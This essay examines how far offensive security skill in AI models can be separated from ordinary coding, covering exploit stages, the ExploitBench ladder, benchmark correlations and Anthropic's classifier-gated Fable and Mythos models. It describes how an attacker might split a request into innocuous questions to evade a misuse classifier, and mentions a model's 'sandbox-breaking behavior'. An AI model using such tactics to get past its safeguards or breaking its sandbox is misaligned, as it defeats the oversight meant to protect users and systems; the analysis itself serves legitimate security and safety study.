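# How separable is offensive security capability from ordinary software engineering skill?

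## Offensive security, software engineering and three meanings of "separable"

Offensive security is the branch of computer security that deals with breaking into systems. It includes finding weaknesses in software, working out how to use them, and moving through a network once inside. Criminals and spies do this work, but so do people whose clients pay them to attack a system because that is a good way to test its defenses. Software engineering is the much larger trade of building software and keeping it running. The two trades share many tools and questions. For example, someone in either trade could send an AI model a few hundred lines of code and ask, "Why does this program crash on this input, and could the crash be dangerous?"

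A developer with a new bug report and an attacker who has spent a week feeding the program broken files might ask the same question about a crash, word for word. The developer is deciding whether the fix can wait until after the weekend, and the attacker is deciding whether to spend a second week on the crash. At least for a while, the correct answer is the same for both. Where could someone separate the two uses so that the developer gets the answer and the attacker does not?

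Suppose a program displays photographs, and each file contains a caption preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as that number specifies. If the number is 80, the program writes 16 bytes too many, overwriting whatever was next in memory, and soon crashes. A developer and an attacker would both find the cause by reproducing the crash, reading the code and watching the memory in a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that someone can inspect it. The developer then adds a line that rejects long captions and a test to catch the mistake if it returns. The attacker instead starts working out which 16 bytes to write, because on a poorly protected system some choice of bytes may make the program run instructions contained in the photograph file.

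### The vocabulary

The mistake in the photograph program is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not permit. NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, collects more than a dozen official definitions that differ on which bugs count. One counts any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, which includes nearly every bug. Others include only weaknesses that could lead to a breach of a security policy. Some cover weaknesses that a person may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", and under those definitions a customer with a corrupt photo and an attacker with a crafted one have run into the same vulnerability.

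An exploit is the code or input that turns a vulnerability into a result an attacker wants. Here it would be a photograph containing the right 16 bytes. Exploit development, the work of making one, is a different job from finding the vulnerability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) distinguishes the two, noting that a person can spot the line of code that might corrupt memory without knowing which input would corrupt it precisely enough to be useful, and that an attack requires knowing both.

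Exploits also differ in how much they achieve. A crash on demand is near the bottom. The strongest common result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker's own instructions run on the target. ExploitBench, a test for AI models by Lee and Brumley, marks out 16 capabilities along the way from merely reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

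A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to report its weaknesses. The tester does much of what an intruder would do. Attack skill can also be tested safely on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds its ranges from several machines with vulnerabilities arranged in sequence. According to Epoch AI, the institute places an AI agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) on the network, gives it an objective and leaves it to find and carry out the whole attack.

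Much of this work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. When Anthropic explained the safeguards on its public model Fable 5, it gave the example of scanning a large body of code for vulnerabilities. Defenders want to scan their own code this way, but attackers can use the same scan as the first stage of an attack.

Everyday software engineering covers more than writing programs. Engineers debug, which means tracing a failure back to its cause. They review one another's changes before those changes go live, and they write tests, many of which deliberately try to make the program fail. The work also includes administering the machines the software runs on, along with their accounts, permissions, network settings, updates and logs. Security is part of all this work. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the US government's cybersecurity glossary, defines application security as finding,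 fixing and preventing vulnerabilities, and engineers do the same for all other kinds of bugs.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two things are separable here if someone can have, remove or recognise one without the other. The question "is hacking separable from coding?" can therefore need different answers depending on who asks it. Someone training a model wants to know which skills come together, while someone running a filter wants to know what a stranger is trying to do.

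Offensive security and software engineering are separable as **tasks** to the extent that their steps differ. With the photograph program, the developer and the attacker do the same work through the diagnosis, after which the developer writes a length check and the attacker starts choosing bytes. The degree of separability depends on where the shared work ends and how much work remains after it. Even the second half of the example question ("could the crash be dangerous?") is part of the shared work. In a test built on the Firefox browser, described in the Mythos 5.1 system card, the model receives crashes in 50 categories and must work out which of them might be exploitable before it builds an exploit. A maintainer with 50 crash reports and limited time has to do something very similar.

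**Capability.** In this sense, the skills are separable if a person or a model can have either one without the other. Offence can exist without engineering. Someone who buys a stolen password and logs in with it has broken into a system without writing any code. Anyone who hopes for a safe coding model cares about the opposite case, engineering without offence. Many competent developers have never written an exploit and could not quickly produce one, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they lack a distinct skill or only months of practice. The difference may matter little for a developer, but it matters a good deal for a model, because a missing skill is an obstacle to a would-be attacker, while the attacker may be able to make up for missing practice with instructions, tools and repeated attempts.

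**Request.** Offensive security and ordinary software engineering are separable in this sense if an observer can tell them apart from what someone asks. The observer might be a human moderator, but at the scale of a public AI service it is usually a misuse classifier, an automated system that checks conversations with a model and blocks those that look like misuse. Any observer's accuracy depends on the evidence available. A single message provides little, a whole session provides more, and a verified name and employer add to that.

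Two distinctions apply to requests, one between engineering and offence and the other between authorised and unauthorised offence. "Write a working exploit for this bug" is clearly a request for offensive work, but its wording doesn't show whether the work is authorised, since a penetration tester and a thief would both phrase it that way. Anthropic acknowledges this about the activities it rates as high-risk dual use, which include exploit development and penetration testing. It says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authority. The text of a request rarely settles either point, because anyone can claim to have an employer and a contract. A topic-level filter ignores purpose and authority and acts only on the subject of a request.

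The photograph program shows that the three answers can differ. "Add a check so that long captions stop crashing it" and "make me a photograph that takes control of it" involve different steps, and any competent observer could tell the requests apart. The capabilities may still be entangled, because both jobs require understanding how the program lays out its memory. A model could fulfil the first request every time and refuse the second every time, yet still be able to carry out the second.

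Instead of requesting the finished photograph, the attacker could ask twenty small questions over a few days about memory layout, compilers and file formats, each of which a computer science student might ask before an exam. The task as a whole is still as distinctive as before, but the requests no longer are, at least to an observer who sees them one at a time.

In a third case, an administrator wants a short script that tries the factory-set password on every machine in the office, to find those where nobody has changed it. An intruder wants the same script for the same office. The request and the steps are identical, and the only difference is whether the owner of the machines gave permission. The script requires hardly any separate offensive capability, because any programmer can write a loop that attempts a login.

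So a result about one sense of "separable" does not carry over to the others. If hacking and coding scores rose together across models, that would be evidence about capability, but it would not show whether a filter could catch the hackers. A filter that caught all of them would still not show whether the model behind it could hack.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

These distinctions had little practical importance while AI models were poor at attack. Over about a year, the same models that people were using to write code became good at it. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities had all dropped dramatically as models got better at reading and reasoning about code. It gave the model only to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers, through Project Glasswing.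 Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that the model was as large an advance at finding vulnerabilities, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to attack, and that the skill had followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy.

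On 9 June 2026 the company released a model of this class to everyone, as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers to screen requests. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that higher-risk questions would go automatically to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. It did so after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for all users. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

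The Amazon researchers had obtained a list of bugs and a demonstration, both of which a good security review produces. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this output as routine defensive work rather than an attack, and says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government evidently took the matter more seriously, at least at first. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats the shutdown as an example of a wider dilemma, which is that the same tools can help both defenders and attackers.

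### Fable and Mythos: one model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model", and the system card for the previous version states that the two share identical weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store a model's skills, so Fable is not a weaker model than Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to organisations and individuals it has vetted. The pair has appeared in three versions so far, numbered 5 (June 2026), 5.1 (September) and 5.2 (November). An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had no public counterpart.

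When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable, the answer usually comes from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user is notified of the switch. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the blocks on Fable 5.2 cover penetration testing and exploit generation, and that an organisation that needs such help can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

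In terms of the three senses, Fable is an attempt to separate requests. Its safeguards leave the attack skill in the weights and are meant to control which conversations can use it. Anthropic said at the June launch that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 on work that never triggers a classifier. A developer who uses Fable to rewrite an old billing system is therefore using the same model that Mythos customers use to build exploits.

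A hacking score for Mythos with its safeguards off therefore measures the weights, while a score for Fable mostly measures the classifier and whatever model answers when the classifier fires. For version 5.1, Anthropic published scores on its tests of attack skill only for Mythos. The classifiers had fired on all of those tests, so Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8.

Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether someone has fixed them, offers narrower access to the same weights. It runs on Mythos 5.2, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get the unrestricted model's ability to find vulnerabilities, but only for this defensive task.

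## Which steps of an attack are ordinary programming

An attack on the photograph program would have six stages. The attacker reads the code to find the flaw, crashes the program on purpose, and judges how much harm the crash could do. The attacker then turns the crash into control over the program's memory, uses that control to run their own instructions, and moves from that machine to others on the network. Most software engineers have done some version of the first three stages, but few have ever built control over another program's memory. The last stage is largely system administration.

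### Finding the flaw

Code review is the everyday counterpart of hunting for vulnerabilities. A careful reviewer of the photograph program and an attacker would both ask where the caption's length comes from and whether anything limits it. The reviewer also has to care whether the code is slow or confusing, while the attacker can ignore those problems and read only the code that a stranger's file can reach.

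Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 practising testers and hackers to compare their work. Testers examine software before its release, while hackers examine it afterwards, often for the rewards that companies pay for bug reports. Both groups described much the same process: gather information about a program, work out how it functions, explore the parts open to outsiders, recognise a vulnerability and report it. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a 2020 study of how to organise such work, adopted this process, adding only a step for choosing which software to examine.

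The two groups nevertheless got different results, which Votipka and colleagues attribute mainly to experience. The hackers had seen more kinds of vulnerability, so they were better at recognizing one. The sample was small, at 25 people, and interviews record how people describe their work. Still, the finding suggests that at this stage a tester mostly lacks knowledge of what to look for, and can learn some of it from other people's bug reports.

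### Reproducing the crash

Developers and attackers both have to show that a suspected bug is real. For a developer this is debugging, and it usually ends with a regression test, which fails if the bug comes back. For the photograph program, the test would be a picture with an 80-byte caption, and an attacker's first successful file would be the same picture.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an AI agent can get in exploiting a known vulnerability. It uses 41 vulnerabilities, all already fixed, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each one, the agent receives a short description, V8's source code and the patch that fixed the bug. It also gets compilers, a debugger and a tool that reports which lines of code a run has touched. An engineer on the V8 team would use much the same materials and tools. The test has 16 steps, grouped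 into five ascending tiers, and the agent gets three attempts to complete them. Each attempt allows 300 turns, and a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The tiers below are Lee and Brumley's, while the matches to everyday programming are an interpretation.

| Tier | What the agent must demonstrate | Nearest everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| 5: coverage (2 steps) | Its input reaches the faulty function and the faulty lines | Checking which lines a test exercises |
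| 4: triggering (3 steps) | Its input makes the vulnerable version crash or otherwise misbehave | Debugging, writing a regression test |
| 3: control inside the sandbox (4 steps) | It can locate and forge V8's internal objects, and read and write memory within a confined region | None for most engineers, though V8's developers know the structures involved |
| 2: control outside the sandbox (5 steps) | It can find out where parts of the program are in memory, and read and write anywhere in the program | None |
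| 1: takeover (2 steps) | It can redirect the program and then run instructions of its own | None |

The strictest step in tier 4 requires an input that crashes the vulnerable version but lets the fixed version exit cleanly. A good regression test must likewise fail before the fix and pass after it. Many of V8's patches include a test that triggers the bug, so the agent starts with part of the work done. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests but kept them.

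How ordinary this work is depends on the engineer. Some of the 41 vulnerabilities are in V8's compiler, which translates a web page's code into machine instructions while the page is running. These bugs rarely cause a crash, because the compiler produces wrong instructions without visibly failing. Tracking one down requires reasoning through several rounds of automatic optimisation, which is routine for a compiler engineer but unfamiliar to someone who builds online shops.

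### What a patch gives away

The patch for the photograph program adds a line that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions learns where the vulnerability is and what triggers it.

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated that inference in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their system compared two versions of a program, without needing the source code, and looked for newly added checks. For each check, it worked out the conditions an input must meet to reach the check and fail it. It then passed those conditions to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, and ran the old version on the resulting input to see whether it misbehaved.

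The paper's running example is a program that receives a whole number below 2³², adds 2 if the number is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The sum wraps around to zero at 2³², so a very large input can produce a tiny sum, and the program then reserves too little memory. The patch checks that the sum is larger than the input. Only the three largest of about 4.3 billion possible inputs fail the check. Random testing would almost never find them, but a solver that has the patch can calculate them directly.

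Brumley and colleagues tried the system on five Microsoft programs and obtained an input for each vulnerability, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. They concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit. This was a problem for Microsoft because about a day passed before 80% of observed computers had even checked for a new update.

The conclusion depends on a generous definition of "exploit". Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a stated safety rule, so an input that only crashed the program could qualify. Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that going from a patch to a working exploit takes many steps, and that the system automated only one of them, in certain cases. Dullien also dismissed the result in *Exploitation and state machines* (2011), describing it as hopping a few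 branches to reach the vulnerability. Eighteen years after the original paper, the ladder Brumley built with Lee rates a plain crash at tier 4 at most.

The objection is right about the word, but it doesn't change the main finding. A patch does contain the location and the trigger, and a machine can often extract both. The system's core operation, producing an input that reaches a chosen line, is also a standard research problem in software testing. However, existing testing techniques failed on several of these vulnerabilities, and the team had to devise a new one. The method also needed the patch to add a check, so it would not have worked if the developer had fixed the photograph program by setting aside more room for captions.

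The later steps took longer to automate. In *PhD Thesis*, a summary of doctoral research on the subject, Heelan recalls that exploit generators before 2016 focused on one simple kind of memory overflow. Heelan thought their design was unlikely to work for more complex bugs or for programs with modern defenses.

### Judging how serious it is

Lee and Brumley suggest using their ladder to help with triage, the job of deciding which crashes to fix first. They would put a report that an agent can take to tier 2 ahead of one where the agent gets no further than a crash.

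How dangerous a crash is depends on what a skilled attacker could build from it, and specialists often misjudge this. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) lists bugs in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, as well as random memory errors caused by faulty hardware. In each case, much of the field was convinced that attackers couldn't use the problem, until someone did. Lee had a similar experience with ExploitBench. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had rejected one route of attack as too complex to work reliably, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview later carried it out.

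A maintainer can avoid guessing which memory errors are dangerous by fixing all of them, but an outside researcher reporting an error to a sceptical company can't. Ford, Soneji and colleagues note in *Watching over the shoulder of a professional* (2024) that well-meaning researchers often have to build the exploit before developers take their report seriously. Deciding which bugs to fix first is an ordinary part of software engineering, but it can lead a defender to build an exploit, which has no counterpart in ordinary programming.

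### Programming a machine nobody documented

People who study exploit development tend to describe it as a form of programming. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how hackers arrived at this view. Early exploits inserted the attacker's own instructions into the target. When some systems stopped running instructions that arrived as data, attackers learned to string together pieces of the target's existing code, using each for a purpose its author had never considered. Bratus and colleagues call the result a "weird machine", in which the borrowed pieces act as instructions and the attacker's input is the program.

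Exploit construction can be divided into three steps. The attacker finds places where input can disturb the target's internal state, reduces those disturbances to a few dependable operations called primitives, and combines the primitives into a program. Much of this would be familiar to an engineer who has wrapped a badly behaved component in a clean interface and then built on it. In ExploitBench, tiers 3 and 2 consist of primitives.

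Dullien's 2017 paper makes the idea precise by treating software as an attempt to imitate the programmer's ideal machine on a general-purpose computer. An ideal photograph viewer, for example, always has either no picture open or a picture whose caption fits. The real computer's memory can be arranged in vastly more ways. Some arrangements represent a state of the ideal machine, and others occur briefly between one such state and the next. Dullien calls the rest weird states because they correspond to nothing in the design.

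An 80-byte caption puts the viewer into a weird state, with a memory layout that nobody planned for. Until something stops it, the viewer keeps applying its normal operations to that layout, and each further piece of input triggers another operation. The attacker can therefore use input as a list of instructions. Dullien defines an exploit as a program that runs on this "weird machine" and breaks one of the original program's security guarantees.

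Dullien illustrates this with a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so someone who sends *n* messages should have at most *n* chances in 2³² of obtaining another person's secret. Dullien writes two versions of the server. One keeps everything in a plain list and searches it from the top. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry stores the location of the next. The attacker may flip a single bit of memory at any moment.

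In the linked version, one flip is enough to make the server read its entries from the wrong place, and the attacker can then collect the secret by sending ordinary messages. Dullien proves that the flip gives no significant advantage against the plain version, because an attacker without it could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra messages. Both versions meet the specification, and a code reviewer would have no obvious reason to reject either. Choosing between them is an everyday engineering decision about speed, but it determines how much an attacker can do with an error.

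Exploit developers thus reason as programmers do, with hypotheses, experiments and a lot of debugging, but they have no manual. Dullien compares a vulnerability to "an assembly language for a computer that has never been programmed before". Assembly language is the most basic form in which people write a computer's instructions. Nobody designed the instructions a vulnerability provides, and the attacker has to discover what each one does by study and experiment.

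Experience with one weird machine helps with the next. Bratus (2017) describes the ways of programming them as stable, learnable and teachable. Lee and Brumley saw something similar in AI agents. The agents appeared to use known techniques for a class of bug rather than memorised exploits, but Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

Bratus and Shubina, in *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, see very little technical difference between writing exploits and ordinary programming. In their account, an exploit performs a computation that the target's engineers did not foresee and its vendor does not want, and it relies on a deeper understanding of how the target really works. They point out that debugging, error recovery and the patching of running programs use the same techniques. Lee and Brumley, by contrast, call the move from triggering a bug to exploiting it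 "an entirely separate skill". Each pair had a reason to favor its view, since Bratus and Shubina were arguing against legal limits on exploits, and Lee and Brumley were presenting a ladder meant to measure the gap.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bratus and Shubina also say that exploits require intimate knowledge of the system's internals. They say an attacker needs it to fit the exploit into its host so that nothing else fails while it runs, which takes more effort than any other part of the exploit. People who write operating systems or browser engines already have much of that knowledge, but most programmers have never needed it.

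ExploitBench shows how the work changes. An engineer with a debugger can read any part of a program's memory directly. For the equivalent step in tier 2, the agent has to make V8 read that memory from code in a web page, despite defenses designed to prevent this. One defense, the sandbox in the table, confines a page's data to its own region of memory. Another places parts of the program at unpredictable addresses. The grader hides a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's code can retrieve it, then repeats the test with the memory rearranged, so an address copied from a published exploit won't work.

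Building an exploit therefore starts to require specialised skill between tiers 4 and 3, where the attacker has to turn a crash into a dependable operation. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses the same ladder, puts its main dividing line one tier higher, at the sandbox boundary, where several public models had stalled. Google's rewards also suggest that few people have the skills for the upper tiers. It offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these vulnerabilities, even though each one already has a public patch.

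An attacker who has general control of memory can usually go on to achieve arbitrary code execution, the top step. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 21 vulnerabilities where it had gained that control. A real attack has further requirements that ExploitBench leaves out. The exploit has to work on versions and machines that the attacker has not seen, a problem familiar to engineers who ship software to the public. It may also have to avoid detection by security software, which few ordinary products need to do.

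### Moving through a network

An intruder who controls one machine usually wants access to another. The intruder finds out which other machines exist, which accounts can log in to them and what each account may do, and then looks for a setting that is too permissive. A system administrator auditing an office network makes the same inventory with many of the same tools. Lee and Brumley separate network attacks from their own subject because such attacks involve configuration and movement between machines and don't require the attacker to construct control over memory.

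Apart from permission, an intruder's work differs from an administrator's mainly in concealment. Administrators want a complete log of what happened, while intruders prefer to leave no record. Administrators routinely set programs to keep running after a restart, but they don't need to disguise those programs so that the owner never notices them. Intruders also have to work with whatever access they can get, whereas an administrator who lacks a password can ask for it.

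### What people find hard

If exploit development is programming on an undocumented machine, learners should struggle with both general programming tasks and the unfamiliar machine. Studies of people at work find both difficulties.

Ford and colleagues analysed 30 recordings, about 36 hours in all, of 11 hackers solving practice puzzles live on YouTube. Mistakes took up 40% of the time on average. The hackers spent 17% of their time debugging mistakes, 11% repairing them and 12% carrying on before they noticed anything was wrong. Mishandling memory while building the exploit took up more time than any other kind of mistake, at 24% of the total. Ford and colleagues compare this to the trouble programming students have with memory, and suggest that better teaching could help both groups. The 40% figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because the team only chose recordings with at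 least one mistake. The puzzles were also of beginner to intermediate difficulty, much easier than exploiting V8.

In *I’m trying to learn. . . and I’m shooting myself in the foot* (2025), Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues watched 37 beginners attempt 51 exploitation exercises. To make the exercises about as easy as possible, the researchers provided the source code, turned off the usual defenses, and supplied a reference sheet listing every command participants would need. They also gave participants a hint every ten minutes. The first named the vulnerability, the second gave its location, and the third outlined a solution.

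Participants were given most of the solution to the first stages, and all but one of the attempts reached the final step, constructing the input that made the exploit work. Only 41% succeeded within the hour. Some of the obstacles had little to do with security, such as working out how to type raw byte values into a program. But participants also lacked security knowledge. They often could not see how to use a vulnerability after being told what it was, and they did not know the terms they needed to search for help.

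The participants were beginners working under a time limit, so the result is weak evidence of what an experienced engineer could do in a month. None of the three studies of people asked experienced engineers and hackers to build the same exploit, which would be the most direct test of how much skill carries over.

The way experts learn suggests that much of ordinary programming skill carries over to offensive security, but slowly. FAU's *Binary Exploitation*, a university study guide, lists C, assembly language and how a running program arranges its memory as prerequisites, all of which are part of an education in systems programming. The rest comes mostly from practice. Mattei and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts said hands-on exercises were their most valuable way of learning. Dullien complains that practitioners rarely write down their knowledge in a form outsiders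 can use, which may be why Ford and colleagues took their title from a hacker's phrase about learning by watching someone else work.

### Where the overlap is greatest and least

Reproducing a crash is the step closest to ordinary programming, since a developer and an attacker can both finish with the same crash-triggering file. Moving through a network is also close in technique, at least until the intruder needs to hide. Developers and attackers follow the same process to find a flaw, but it helps to know many examples, and most developers have not learned them. Developers triage bugs routinely, although doing it accurately can require an exploit developer's knowledge. The overlap is smallest in gaining control over memory in a well-defended program such as V8.

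That ordering holds for memory bugs, but much software fails in simpler ways. Lee and Brumley observe that exploiting a web application vulnerability is essentially a single step, with no series of primitives to build first. Suppose an online shop shows each customer's invoice at a web address ending in a number, and doesn't check whether the person opening it is that customer. A tester who changes the number and sees a stranger's invoice has found, reproduced and exploited the vulnerability without writing any code.

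## Do coding scores and hacking scores rise together?

If the early stages of an attack are mostly ordinary programming, AI models that write good code should also be fairly good at hacking, at least until they have to gain control of another program's memory. Researchers have tested many models on both skills, but a correlation between the scores would be hard to interpret because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, including skills that have little to do with each other.

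### How to test for a shared ability

Suppose each model on a list has two scores, *x* on a coding test and *y* on a hacking test. The usual measure of how closely they follow each other is the correlation coefficient, *r*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over all the models. A model adds to the numerator if it is above average on both tests or below average on both, and subtracts from it if it is above average on one and below on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Researchers sometimes apply the formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores, which gives a rank correlation.

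A high *r* doesn't show that the two skills have anything special in common. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. With scores from many tests, a researcher can look for a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. The psychologist Charles Spearman invented this method to study human intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies it to the scores of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks.

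Comparing how well coding, mathematics and general knowledge scores predict hacking scores helps show how separable hacking is from coding. If all three predict hacking equally well, the correlation between coding and hacking may only reflect that some models are better overall.

### Seven models from 2025

In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a table that can be used to compare coding and hacking scores on a small scale. Two of the tests measure hacking. CVE-Bench asks models to exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications, and Cybench has 40 puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. SWE-bench Verified tests coding by asking models to fix real problems reported in public software projects. Newer models have long since passed these scores,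 so they only illustrate the method here. The last two rows are correlations calculated from CAISI's figures.

| Model | CVE-Bench (hacking) | Cybench (hacking) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | OTIS-AIME (maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 91.9 | 86.9 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
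| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| *r* with CVE-Bench | – | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| *r* with Cybench | 0.80 | – | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

GPT-5 beat the average by 12.5 points on SWE-bench and 19.3 points on CVE-Bench, so it adds the product of those differences, 241, to the numerator. Adding the other six models brings the numerator to about 1,140. Dividing by the denominator, about 1,297, gives 0.88.

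Coding predicts CVE-Bench much better than maths or science does, as we would expect if coding and hacking were specially linked. But maths predicts Cybench slightly better than coding does, possibly because capture-the-flag competitions often include cipher-breaking puzzles, while attacking web applications requires knowledge of how they are built. The difference could also be chance, since there are only seven models. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from 0.37 to 0.98. For the correlation of 0.74, it runs from −0.04 to 0.96, which is consistent with no link.

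Much of the apparent link between coding and Cybench also comes from one weak model. DeepSeek R1, the oldest of the seven, came last on both hacking tests and on coding. Without it, the correlation between SWE-bench and Cybench falls to 0.45, lower than the 0.60 correlation between maths and Cybench. The correlation between SWE-bench and CVE-Bench hardly changes, at 0.85. Among the other six models, the clearest exception to the link between coding and hacking is gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that came second on Cybench and second to last on SWE-bench.

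### The general factor

Larger analyses find that scores on most AI benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI compared public benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so scores match only slightly more closely when two tests cover the same subject. Ranking CAISI's seven models in the same way gives a correlation of 0.89 between SWE-bench and CVE-Bench, which is above these medians, and 0.56 between SWE-bench and Cybench, which is below them.

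Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations between test scores. Its example is a set of results running from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A fairer comparison would use models released within a few months of each other, but there are fewer of those, so the estimates would be noisier.

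The best-known attempt to relate dangerous skills to a general factor is *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues examined which AI safety tests measured anything other than general ability. They took models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum was each model's capabilities score. For 26 chat models, it captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

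Ren and colleagues then compared the capabilities score with results on a test of hazardous knowledge, including knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Models scored higher on this test for knowing less, so the cybersecurity part's correlation of −86.0% means that hazardous knowledge was strongly correlated with general ability. None of the 12 ordinary benchmarks involved writing software, so the result cannot show whether coding is more closely linked to hacking than other skills are.

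Security knowledge also doesn't guarantee the ability to carry out an attack. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that the best models they tested scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in multi-step contests of attack and defense.

A general factor can arise for two reasons, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a contingent world, the abilities are independent, but developers work to improve each one because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters to anyone hoping to build a coding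 model that can't hack, because only in the contingent world could a developer simply stop working to improve hacking.

In Epoch AI's own data, one general component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and a second, much weaker one separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at maths as a side effect.

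Models trained narrowly for coding provide a more direct test. *CyberGym* (2025) gave models descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities and asked them to produce an input that crashes the faulty program. Three models tuned for SWE-bench solved 2.0% or less, while Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, solved 17.9%. The low scores are surprising because reproducing a crash is the part of an attack closest to everyday debugging. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding-focused model scored level with or below other open models on hacking tests, although it says safety training may have affected some of the behaviour it measured.

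The tuned models may have been worse at coding than their SWE-bench scores implied. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that any one coding benchmark is a noisy and partial measure of coding ability, especially once developers have optimised a model for it. If so, the tuned models had learned to fix the kind of bugs in SWE-bench, and their *CyberGym* results reflected weaknesses in programming as much as in hacking.

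### Growth in the length of tasks

Benchmarks eventually stop being informative because the best models solve nearly every task. Another way to compare the two skills is by the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, measured in the time a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It also derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, which it calls a related but broader skillset, from the results of METR, a research group that tests AI models. At those rates, task lengths grow about sixfold a year in hacking and sevenfold in software engineering.

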